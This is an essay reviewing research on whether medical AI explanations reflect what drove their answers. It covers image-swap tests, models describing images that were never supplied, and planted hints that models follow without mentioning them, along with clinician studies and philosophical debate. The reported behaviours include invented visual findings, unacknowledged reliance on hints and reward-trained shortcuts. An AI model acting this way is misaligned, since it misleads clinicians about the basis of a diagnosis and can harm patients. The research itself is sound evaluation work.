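A changed answer is usually stronger evidence of what the answer depended on than an unchanged one. If a hint turns a wrong answer into a right one, the hint probably caused the change, as long as the model doesn't also change its answer when researchers repeat the question without the hint. If researchers remove one reason and the answer stays the same, it may still depend on another good reason.

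### The same answer for a different scan

In an example from *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026), a model received a CT scan of the abdomen and the question "Is the liver normal?" The model wrote that it needed to assess the liver's size and shape and look for masses or areas of abnormal density, then concluded that the liver appeared normal.

The researchers then kept the question but swapped the CT scan for a chest X-ray. The model wrote that a chest X-ray doesn't give a detailed view of the liver, but it still described a liver of normal size and shape with no obvious abnormal density, and again answered that the liver appeared normal.

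The second rationale is clearly unreliable, because the model described details that its own output had just called hard to see in the image. The swap also casts doubt on the first rationale but doesn't prove it unreliable, since the model may have read the CT scan properly and defaulted to "normal" only when it couldn't see the liver. A CT scan of a liver with an obvious tumour would be a better test, because a model that still answered "normal" would not be using the image.

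The model in this example is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, trained with reinforcement learning on medical questions without images. This training rewards the model when its final answer matches the answer key, whatever its reasoning. A second version was trained the same way, but on questions with images. Given the chest X-ray, it replied that it couldn't say whether the liver was normal.

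However, on 400 questions from four public collections, the version trained with images was the least sensitive to a swapped image. The table's last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Version | Accuracy with the right image | Answers that changed with another image | Correct answers that stayed correct with another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.5% | 48.2% | 53% |
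| Trained on text only | 56.2% | 50.0% | 52% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 39.8% | 60% |

The gain in accuracy was about nine questions and could easily be chance. The fall in sensitivity, about 34 questions, is less likely to be. The image-trained version described visual findings in 70% of its responses, and in 61% of those responses its answer stayed the same when it was given a different image.

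Zafar and colleagues overstate their result when they say that 60% of this version's answers ignored the image entirely. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, and a perfect reader would often give the same answer for two different patients. The results on one collection, PMC-VQA, are better evidence. With swapped images, the original model's accuracy fell from 50% to 25%, but the image-trained version's fell only from 57% to 44%. That version had trained on PMC-VQA questions, so it may have learned patterns in their wording that help to predict the answer. The reward would have reinforced this, just as an ordinary classifier's loss allows it to use a hospital's marker.

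### Descriptions of images that don't exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them to leading models with no picture attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

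The invented findings were often alarming. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. It reported diseases, including heart attacks and melanomas, more often than normal results. A hospital could get such a report if an upload failed and no one noticed.

The team also measured how much of a model's test score survives without images:

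mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The average score over four models and six tests was 70% to 80%. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would be right. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions, so a model with 75% accuracy could keep two thirds of it by guessing at random. Two other medical tests had five options per question, so guessing would get 20% right. The following results come from the paper's counts for these tests.

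| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (clinical images) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |

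Without images, all three models did much better than random guessing. But the counts for Gemini 3 Pro show that, in both of these tests, images added more accuracy than the model had without them. This contradicts the paper's statement that accuracy without images was the larger of the two for every model and test. Gemini 3 Pro was also the most accurate of the three with images and the least accurate without them, so a higher score doesn't have to come from being better at guessing without images.

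Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray test, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. But the model had invented all the visual findings in them or guessed them from the wording of the questions, so none of its correct answers could have depended on the X-ray. It had learned patterns in one collection of questions and would be no use for diagnosing a real patient from an X-ray.

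GPT-5.1 scored lower in most categories when researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Tests that tell a model to guess may therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

*Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of two open models, offers a partial explanation. It looked for patterns in the models' internal values and found signs of two processes. In one, the model behaves as if it had been given an image. In the other, it answers from the statistics of the text and barely uses visual information. Cleaning up the wording of training questions might help with the second process but probably not the first.

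### When the text is good evidence

A model can sometimes reach a justified diagnosis without using the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from 1,141 cases published by the medical journal *JAMA*, and GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. These cases include detailed histories, and clinicians who reviewed the test judged that most could be solved from the text. If a model reaches a diagnosis from the text but attributes it to the image, it misreports the basis of its answer, but the patient's history still justifies the diagnosis.

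To rule out this innocent explanation, the team picked 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the image and 37.7% without it, compared with 20% for guessing. The model may have memorised some of the questions, which are public, or known which diagnoses are often correct in the quiz. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer, as a careful doctor would.

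For 40 questions, Gu's team replaced the image with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The team sees this as evidence that models rely on memorised pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the new images would have scored close to zero, so GPT-5 must have used many of them. The team also acknowledges that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

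Text can also override an image the model can read. Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, tested GPT-4V Turbo on 945 cases from the same quiz. It got 37% right from the image alone, 48% from the text alone and 63% from both. The team then added misleading text to the 348 cases the model had answered correctly from the image alone. When a fictional colleague suggested a wrong diagnosis, accuracy fell from 100% to 27%. A made-up patient history pointing to the wrong disease cut it to 7%. The 100% baseline is somewhat inflated, because the model might have missed a few of these cases on a second try, but that can't account for drops this large.

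One case from the study shows why a swap alone can't prove that a rationale is false. Given a photograph of a rash under ultraviolet light, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed erythrasma, a bacterial skin infection, and noted that it glows coral red under this light. Without the photograph, it gave the same diagnosis because the question mentioned ultraviolet light. Both are sound medical reasons. The model didn't need the photograph to reach its answer, but it could still have used it. Radiologists also read scans with the patient's history in mind, and Buckley and colleagues point out that a written interpretation can lead doctors to overlook what a scan shows.

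### Hiding the evidence or contradicting it

*MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models detect when the evidence for an answer is missing. Radiologists prepared 300 cases and drew a box around the relevant part of each image. For some questions, the researchers greyed out this box. The radiologists wrote other questions with a false premise, such as asking about a finding that the image clearly doesn't show. Each question had five options, one of which was to reject the premise or call the image inadequate.

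The table gives results for an independent radiologist and four of the 16 vision models. The last column is accuracy when only the relevant area was visible minus accuracy when that area was hidden. When it was hidden, the right response was to decline.

| | Accuracy on the original questions | False premises not rejected | Visible minus hidden, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 95.3% | 5.8% | +4.5 |
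| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.7% | 22.0% | +22.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.0% | 22.3% | +49.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.0% | 36.8% | +12.0 |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 53.0% | +3.6 |

The gap in the last column isn't a good measure by itself of whether a model uses the image. A large gap means that the model did well when the evidence was visible but often answered anyway when it wasn't. The radiologist's gap is small because the radiologist did well in both situations. GPT-4o's gap is even smaller, but its other scores are much worse.

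The same study has the best evidence that current models do use images. Radiologists had screened the original questions to make sure they required the image. As the researchers blurred the images and finally removed them, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 65.9% to 9.1%. Its accuracy on questions answerable from text barely changed, so the blur hadn't simply made its answers worse in general. In other tests, models keep most of their score without images, and the choice of questions probably explains much of the difference.

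Jiang and colleagues had the models reply with a single letter and no reasoning, so their results show what the answers depended on but not whether that dependence would have appeared in a rationale. Models might also reject more false premises if they could reason first. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

Greyed-out boxes have the same weakness as black squares in heat map tests, because they look unlike anything a hospital would produce. A model may treat a blank image as a sign that something is wrong, but answer from another patient's scan as if it were the right one. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models' average confidence on yes-or-no questions was about 0.79 with a black image or none, and 0.90 with a random medical image. Even 0.79 is high when there is no picture to answer from, but the 0.90 is more worrying, and a test that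 used only blank images would miss it.

### Deleting a stated reason

For questions without images, researchers can test a model's reasons one at a time. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to list up to five reasoning steps and copy the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out the supporting words for one step and asked the question again.

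The answer changed after only about 10% of these deletions. If a model cites silver hair, pale skin and repeated infections as signs of a rare immune disorder, deleting the silver hair usually makes no difference. That may mean the silver hair was never a real reason, or that the other two signs were enough, as they might be for a doctor. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps matter. Deleting all the cited facts together would be more informative.

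They also report that deletions helped more often than they harmed, which they take as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The figures don't really support this. The "harm" rate is the share of initially right answers that a deletion spoiled, and the "help" rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it fixed. ChatGPT started with 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Its published results imply a harm rate of about 5% and a help rate of about a third, which means between four and five answers spoiled and between two and three fixed. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models. ChatGPT's eight wrong answers were probably also its least certain, so some might have changed on a second run with nothing deleted.

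*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a more complete design. For each fact in a question, such as the patient's age or a test result, it measures how much changing the fact affects the answer and how often the model's explanations mention it. A model scores well if its explanations mostly mention the facts with the largest effects. On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. Clinical test results often had a large effect on the answer, but the explanations mentioned some far more often than others. The ranking of the models is uncertain because, with only 30 questions, the plausible range for GPT-3.5's score is 0.18 to 0.77.

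### Planting a hint

Afolabi's team also added a hint to each question, naming one option as correct. When the hint was true, the three models got 99% to 100% right, compared with 86% to 92% in the deletion experiment before the team deleted anything. Roughly 8 to 14 of each model's 100 answers were therefore right because of the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned it. This is probably the clearest demonstration that a model can answer correctly and leave the real cause out of its rationale, because the researchers supplied the cause themselves.

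False hints were nearly as powerful, leading ChatGPT to choose the wrong option they pointed to in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the false hint about half the time, which would have given a reader some warning, but it followed the hint as readily as the other models. The researchers searched the explanations for set phrases, so they could have missed subtle acknowledgements.

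The order of the choices had much less effect. Afolabi's team showed the models three worked examples in which the answer was always B, then asked a question with a different answer. The models wrongly picked B only 1% to 2% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but this wasn't a failure, since the pattern hadn't influenced the answers. When Gu's team shuffled the options of the 175 image questions, GPT-5 lost ten correct answers without the images and gained eight with them, which could well be chance.

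In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language models on chest X-ray questions. They planted cues by altering the text or image of each question, then scored the resulting explanations on several scales. Proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4% on causal attribution, which concerns whether an explanation credits what influenced the answer. These scores may not equal the share of explanations that mentioned a cue. The two groups were much closer on clinical fidelity, at 36.1% and 31.7%. Some open-source models also matched the proprietary ones on accuracy, so a hospital that compared only their answers would have missed the difference in attribution.

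Four radiologists' ratings agreed fairly well with the scoring on attribution (a rank correlation of 0.67) but less well on clinical fidelity (0.39), so the attribution result is more dependable. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did.

Moll and colleagues also found that a model can mention a planted cue without grounding its explanation in the X-ray. For example, a rationale might cite the referral note's suggestion of pneumonia and then describe a white patch that did not affect the answer. Developers could therefore train a model to mention every hint without making the rest of its rationale more faithful.

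## How do clinicians respond to a right answer with a bad explanation?

A clinician may reject a right answer because its explanation is bad. Suppose a system correctly reports a pneumothorax on an emergency patient's X-ray, but its heat map highlights the shoulder. A junior doctor who can't see the faint edge of the collapsed lung decides the system is wrong and sends the patient home.

The clinician may instead accept the answer and act on the explanation. Suppose a system correctly flags a mammogram but marks an old scar in the right breast, when the cancer is in the left. The radiologist calls the woman back for an ultrasound of the right breast, finds only the scar and tells her nothing is wrong. A written rationale can cause similar harm. If a model correctly diagnoses iron-deficiency anaemia but attributes it to the patient's diet, a doctor may prescribe iron tablets and never look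 for the bleeding bowel tumour causing it.

Often neither harm occurs. The clinician may already know the answer, ignore the explanation, or take a second look because of the AI's flag and find the real abnormality.

### Rejecting correct advice

*Fool Me Once?* tested 85 medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, each shown with some patient details and one finding suggested by the AI, such as pneumonia. They rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The AI's suggestion appeared alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The researchers rotated the X-rays among these four formats so that none had harder X-rays than the others. The AI's suggestion was correct for 70% of the X-rays.

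The "confusing" cases, which resemble explainability failures, are one of the study's four combinations of advice and explanation.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated poor | Confusing | Revealing |
| Explanation rated good | Convincing | Misleading |

Across the confusing and misleading cases, participants were 4.9 percentage points less accurate with a heat map than with no explanation. They were 3.9 points less accurate with both a heat map and text, which could be chance (p = 0.06), and showed no such drop with text alone. The 4.9-point drop includes both right advice that participants rejected and wrong advice that they accepted, so the drop for right advice alone could be larger or smaller. Some of the study's results were no longer significant after correction for multiple testing.

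When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, and 5.7 points more accurate than with both together. This doesn't show that they used the text well, because they agreed with the AI more often when it gave a written explanation, whether or not it was right. When the advice was wrong, this tendency made them 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps. They also spent no extra time on cases with poor explanations, so they probably weren't investigating the mismatches.

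In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap when the explanation consisted of citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. For each question they then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

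In 171 of these decisions, the physician started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one. Physicians switched to the right answer in 93 of the 121 cases (77%) where they thought at least one passage supported it, but in only 17 of the 50 (34%) where they thought none did. The difference probably overstates the effect of bad citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, and those who were sure of a different answer may have been more willing to dismiss them.

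Distrusting an answer with poor support is also partly reasonable. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. The model was right on 93% of the questions where a majority found a supporting passage and on 66% of the rest, so missing support was a warning sign. But these percentages imply that a physician who rejected every unsupported answer would also have rejected about 25 of the model's roughly 168 right answers (15%).

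Radiologists seem to have been less sensitive to errors in written reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's when GPT-4 was right.

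| Format | Explanation correct | Explanation incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 75.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% |

The falls in the first two rows may not mean that the radiologists rejected the advice. The researchers didn't assign the explanations at random, and the cases that GPT-4 explained badly may also have been harder for the radiologists. Judging by the percentages, the 81.2% seems to come from just two cases. The step-by-step figures seem to come from eight cases each, which would mean that half of GPT-4's right diagnoses in that format had an incorrect explanation. The difference between 90.8% and 94.0% would then be six decisions out of 184.

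Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate group, 12.2 points above the control group, and Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them tell good advice from bad. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, errors in it should have made them doubt the diagnosis at least sometimes, but they may have noticed the errors and recognised that the diagnosis was right anyway. GPT-4 was also right more often in this format (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain diagnosis and 65% for the top entry in the list), which probably explains some of the gain.

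#### Deliberately faulty explanations

An experiment can separate the effect of the explanation from the difficulty of the case by keeping the advice the same and replacing the reasons. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this with an AI system that recommends insulin doses and lists the factors behind each one. The researchers shuffled the factors and their effects, so a list might give high blood sugar as a reason to lower the dose. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled reasons was medically plausible. Eight clinicians, who didn't know about the shuffling, used the system on ten cases.

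The clinicians benefited from the system when its explanations were genuine, but with faulty explanations the benefit shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for the four junior clinicians. This is good evidence that bad explanations can reduce or cancel the benefit of useful advice, though the experiment was very small. The benefit score also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so some of the loss may have come from clinicians sensibly becoming less confident when given nonsensical reasons, without changing the dose.

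Larger experiments outside medicine have had similar results. *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) had 136 people identify bird species with AI help, and notes that few earlier studies had considered incorrect explanations for correct advice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reviews such research. In one bird experiment, incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In another experiment, people classified buildings by architectural style, and those who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked alone. If the same happens in medicine, a trainee could learn a false sign of disease from a system whose diagnoses are all correct.

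### When the answer itself is wrong

Explainability failure is easy to confuse with the case where an explanation makes a wrong answer convincing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) calls the first a failed explanation and the second a misleading one, and describes the second as perhaps worse. Several of the best-known clinical experiments are about wrong answers.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a biased model. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to The Hospitalist, they viewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, and 226 saw explanations with the AI's predictions while 231 did not. The predictions covered pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive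 pulmonary disease.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians' baseline accuracy was about 73%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The team trained other models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heat maps did not prevent the loss, even when they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heat map highlighted areas outside the lungs.

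The biased model would be right about an 85-year-old who did have pneumonia, and a heat map over the bones would be an explainability failure. The experiment gives only indirect evidence about such patients. Clinicians who overlook a bad heat map when the diagnosis is wrong would probably also overlook it when the diagnosis is right, and would keep the correct diagnosis. That would make the first harm less common, but it would also mean that heat maps were not exposing bad models as intended.

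Convincing explanations for wrong answers have a clearer effect. In *Fool Me Once?*, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a comparatively well-rated written explanation than when it had none. Chanda and colleagues looked at physicians who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the model. These physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 when one did.

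Showing physicians the model's reasoning doesn't necessarily help them. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received biased answers did no better after seeing the reasoning behind them. Experience may help somewhat. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations from language models made lay people defer more to the AI, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

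The form of the explanation also matters. In a randomised American experiment, 220 physicians read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw boxes around the relevant part of the X-ray (local explanations), and others saw comparisons with a typical example of the disease (global explanations). When the advice was correct, physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with comparisons. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was correct.

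Radiologists had drawn the boxes to look like the output of a good system, so this experiment didn't pair correct advice with a clearly misplaced box. But if physicians accept boxes quickly and with little checking, they may also accept one in the wrong place, which is how the second harm begins.

Most other studies compare explanations with no explanation, without separating good explanations from bad. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. In an experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the more reliable, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat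 map as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Explanations can have little effect on average because they help in some cases and hurt in others, which is why *Fool Me Once?* also found no significant overall difference between its four conditions.

### What reading experiments cannot show about practice

None of these experiments recorded whether a misplaced mark led a clinician to examine the wrong part of the body. Participants only gave a diagnosis or a dose for each case. The experiments would have scored the radiologist in the earlier example as correct for calling the woman back, despite the radiologist examining the wrong breast.

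The closest evidence comes from Johns Hopkins, where the radiologists who saw Transpara's marks missed 7 of the 13 cancers with misplaced marks and 3 of the 175 with correct ones. The misplaced marks may have drawn attention away from the cancers, but the same pattern would appear if those cancers were harder to see. A better test would show different radiologists the same mammogram and score, with the mark on the cancer for some, elsewhere for others and left out for the rest.

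The experiments also make participants pay more attention to explanations than they would in a busy clinic. Chanda and colleagues required participants to rate every cited passage, and *Fool Me Once?* asked how useful each explanation had been. In practice, clinicians may not look at the heat map, or may learn over several months to ignore it. Bad explanations could also lower trust in the whole system over time. Participants in *Fool Me Once?* thought the model with heat maps was about 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate. An hour-long experiment can't show whether that impression would fade or grow.

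Distrust can stop an AI system from helping in practice. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Copenhagen that analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. On past calls, it had recognised more arrests than the dispatchers had, and sooner. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't. They rarely acted adequately on the alerts, even though they knew how well the system had performed. The alerts came with no explanation, so these were not explainability failures, and the many false alarms may have contributed as much as the lack of explanations.

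## Does an accurate diagnostic system need to justify its answers?

The Copenhagen dispatchers knew that their system was good at recognising cardiac arrests, but it gave them no grounds for individual alerts. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a good record of accuracy should be enough. If it is, an explainability failure in a well-tested system is a minor defect, but if doctors also need grounds for each patient's diagnosis, the failure is a reason to hesitate before acting.

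### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued for putting accuracy first. As Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard recount in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023), London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. On this view, patients mostly care whether something works, and a model that is easier to understand but misses more disease will harm some of them. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing but false theories. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

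Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think the comparison with drugs is misguided. They compare AI systems to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because users need to control the ways the machines can fail. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, argue that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information. A classifier with fixed parameters doesn't change in this way, though the scanners and patients it is used with change over time.

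London's argument also defends systems that give no reasons, which is different from defending systems that give bad reasons. Aspirin doesn't come with a false account of how it works, but a heat map that highlights the patient's shoulder is a false or useless account of the diagnosis. A doctor may believe it, or may doubt a correct diagnosis because of it.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system helps patients only if doctors act on its answers, and that experts tend to reject algorithms they find opaque. In an invented example, one system finds 95 of 100 cancers, but doctors act on only 60% of its correct alerts, so 57 patients benefit. A more understandable system finds 85, but doctors act on 80% of its correct alerts, so 68 patients benefit. In reading experiments, however, real explanations often brought no such gain. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist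 Cynthia Rudin, who argues that understandable models can often match the accuracy of opaque ones. If so, there would be less need to trade accuracy for understandability.

### Trusting a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the accuracy-first view a philosophical basis called computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a result, such as a recommended chemotherapy dose, if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four kinds of evidence for this:

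- tests against known solutions and real data
- checks that the results aren't an artefact of the way the model was built
- a record of successful use
- the judgement of experts

None of these requires anyone to follow the algorithm's steps.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a heat map only moves the problem to a second procedure, which a doctor who can't see inside the classifier has no better reason to trust. This is a good objection to an untested map, but testers can hide the highlighted area and see whether the classifier's answer changes. That is the same sort of evidence Durán and Jongsma accept for the classifier itself. Their position on transparency isn't entirely consistent, as Véliz and colleagues point out, since they write at one point that it is necessary for reliability and elsewhere that it isn't required.

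Even Durán and Jongsma accept that being justified in believing a system's output doesn't settle what to do about it. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection, some doctors will give antibiotics immediately, while others will wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma add that doctors should at least be able to judge whether a system's output is reasonable. A doctor who is given only a score of 0.92 for a scan can do this only if they can read the scan themselves.

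### What an explanation can show about one patient

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors raised a more practical objection in 2021. They want thorough validation to come first, because they think current explanation methods can't justify individual decisions. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help people study a model in general, but a doctor looking at one patient often can't tell whether the explanation is sensible and relies on intuition instead. If a map highlights a kidney, for example, the doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

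Ghassemi does think explanations should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports on one of her talks. But explanations aren't always necessary for that, since a radiologist found the chest drain shortcut just by looking through a network's mistakes.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while an item in a patient's record has a clear meaning. If a system gives high blood glucose as its main reason for a warning, a doctor who knows the sample was contaminated can discount the warning. The objection is also weaker for mammography products whose marks show what triggered the flag.

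They also deny that we have to choose between validation and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and the patients in them may not resemble those in ordinary clinics. If an explanation shows early on that a model is medically implausible, developers can drop it before anyone pays for a trial. This is a good argument for using explanations during development, but it doesn't show that a doctor needs one for every patient.

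### Signs that only the model detects

Strictly requiring justification could mean discarding useful discoveries. For example, a commercial model correctly marked spots on some mammograms four years before diagnosis, when radiologists could see nothing there. An expert shown those marks at the time could have found no medical reason for them.

A shortcut would be just as hard to explain, though, and only follow-up can distinguish it from a real sign of disease. Until then, a validated score might justify an extra scan, but an unexplained mark on normal-looking tissue is a weak reason for surgery.

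### Past patients and new ones

A diagnostic system's reliability figures come from patients on whom it has already been tested. Räz and Beisbart argue that the predictive success of deep networks is a brute fact that current theory doesn't explain. If they are right, nobody can use current theory to predict where that success will stop.

Véliz and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that grades cancers in an area with a toxic factory. When a scan is unclear, it uses the patient's postcode and correctly grades the cancer as serious. Five years later, the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still grades these cancers as serious. To illustrate with invented numbers, the rule might have been right for 70 of 100 unclear scans while the factory was open and only 30 of 100 afterwards.

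The hospital may not notice that it is overtreating patients. Once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can observe whether it would have been harmless, so Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. An explanation that named the postcode could have prompted someone who knew about the closure to ask for a new test.

Durán and Jongsma can reply that their list of evidence can be extended, so a hospital could require regular retesting. But retesting takes time. Suppose a system's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. By a standard calculation, a hospital needs roughly 85 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. At one such patient a week, collecting enough cases takes more than a year and a half, and the hospital must also find out which cases the system missed.

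Sometimes people use an accurate model to answer the wrong question. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care could have turned away the patients who needed it most. Supporters of the accuracy-first view say the remedy is to validate a system for the exact decision it will inform. That would work, but somebody first has to realise that predicting deaths is different from deciding who needs intensive care, and seeing "asthma" listed as a reassuring factor makes that much easier.

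### Locations and reasons that people can dispute

To biopsy a breast, a doctor needs the correct location as well as a probability of cancer, and either the system or the radiologist has to supply it. Both sides can accept this, because the location is part of the answer. A developer who scores detections by lesion is still measuring accuracy, so requiring a correct location doesn't mean requiring an explanation of how the network found it.

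Disputes over a diagnosis are harder to settle when the system doesn't justify its answer. A colleague can check the claim that there is an 18 mm mass in the left breast, but has nothing to check in a score of 89 out of 100. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) argues that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis to the patient. Véliz and colleagues worry most about treatment. If an opaque system recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient can't find out whether the recommendation prioritizes a longer life over avoiding pain.

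Durán and Jongsma respond that a system could show several treatments with their risks, and that the doctor would need to explain those options but not the algorithm. This mostly answers the worry about treatment, but it doesn't help a patient who doubts the diagnosis. A faulty rationale doesn't help that patient much either, because the diagnosis may still be right even if the patient shows that the stated reason is false. The model may never have depended on that reason.

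Hatherley and colleagues draw a useful distinction between explaining an answer and justifying it. An explanation describes how a system reached its answer, while a justification shows why the answer is a good one. A heat map that accurately highlights a chest drain explains the answer "pneumothorax" but doesn't justify it.

### Right by luck

Suppose someone sees that a clock reads 8:14 and believes it. The time is 8:14, but the clock stopped long ago. Philosophers generally say that this person has a true and reasonable belief but doesn't know the time. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, compares this with a COVID-19 detector that is usually right but relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders.

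According to one popular account, the missing condition is safety. A belief is safe if it would also be true in similar situations where the person still held it. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from the marker that a portable X-ray machine leaves on its images. It correctly flags a patient who has pneumonia, but it would also have flagged the same patient if they had been X-rayed at the bedside for heart failure instead. A doctor who accepts the diagnosis therefore has a true belief that could easily have been false.

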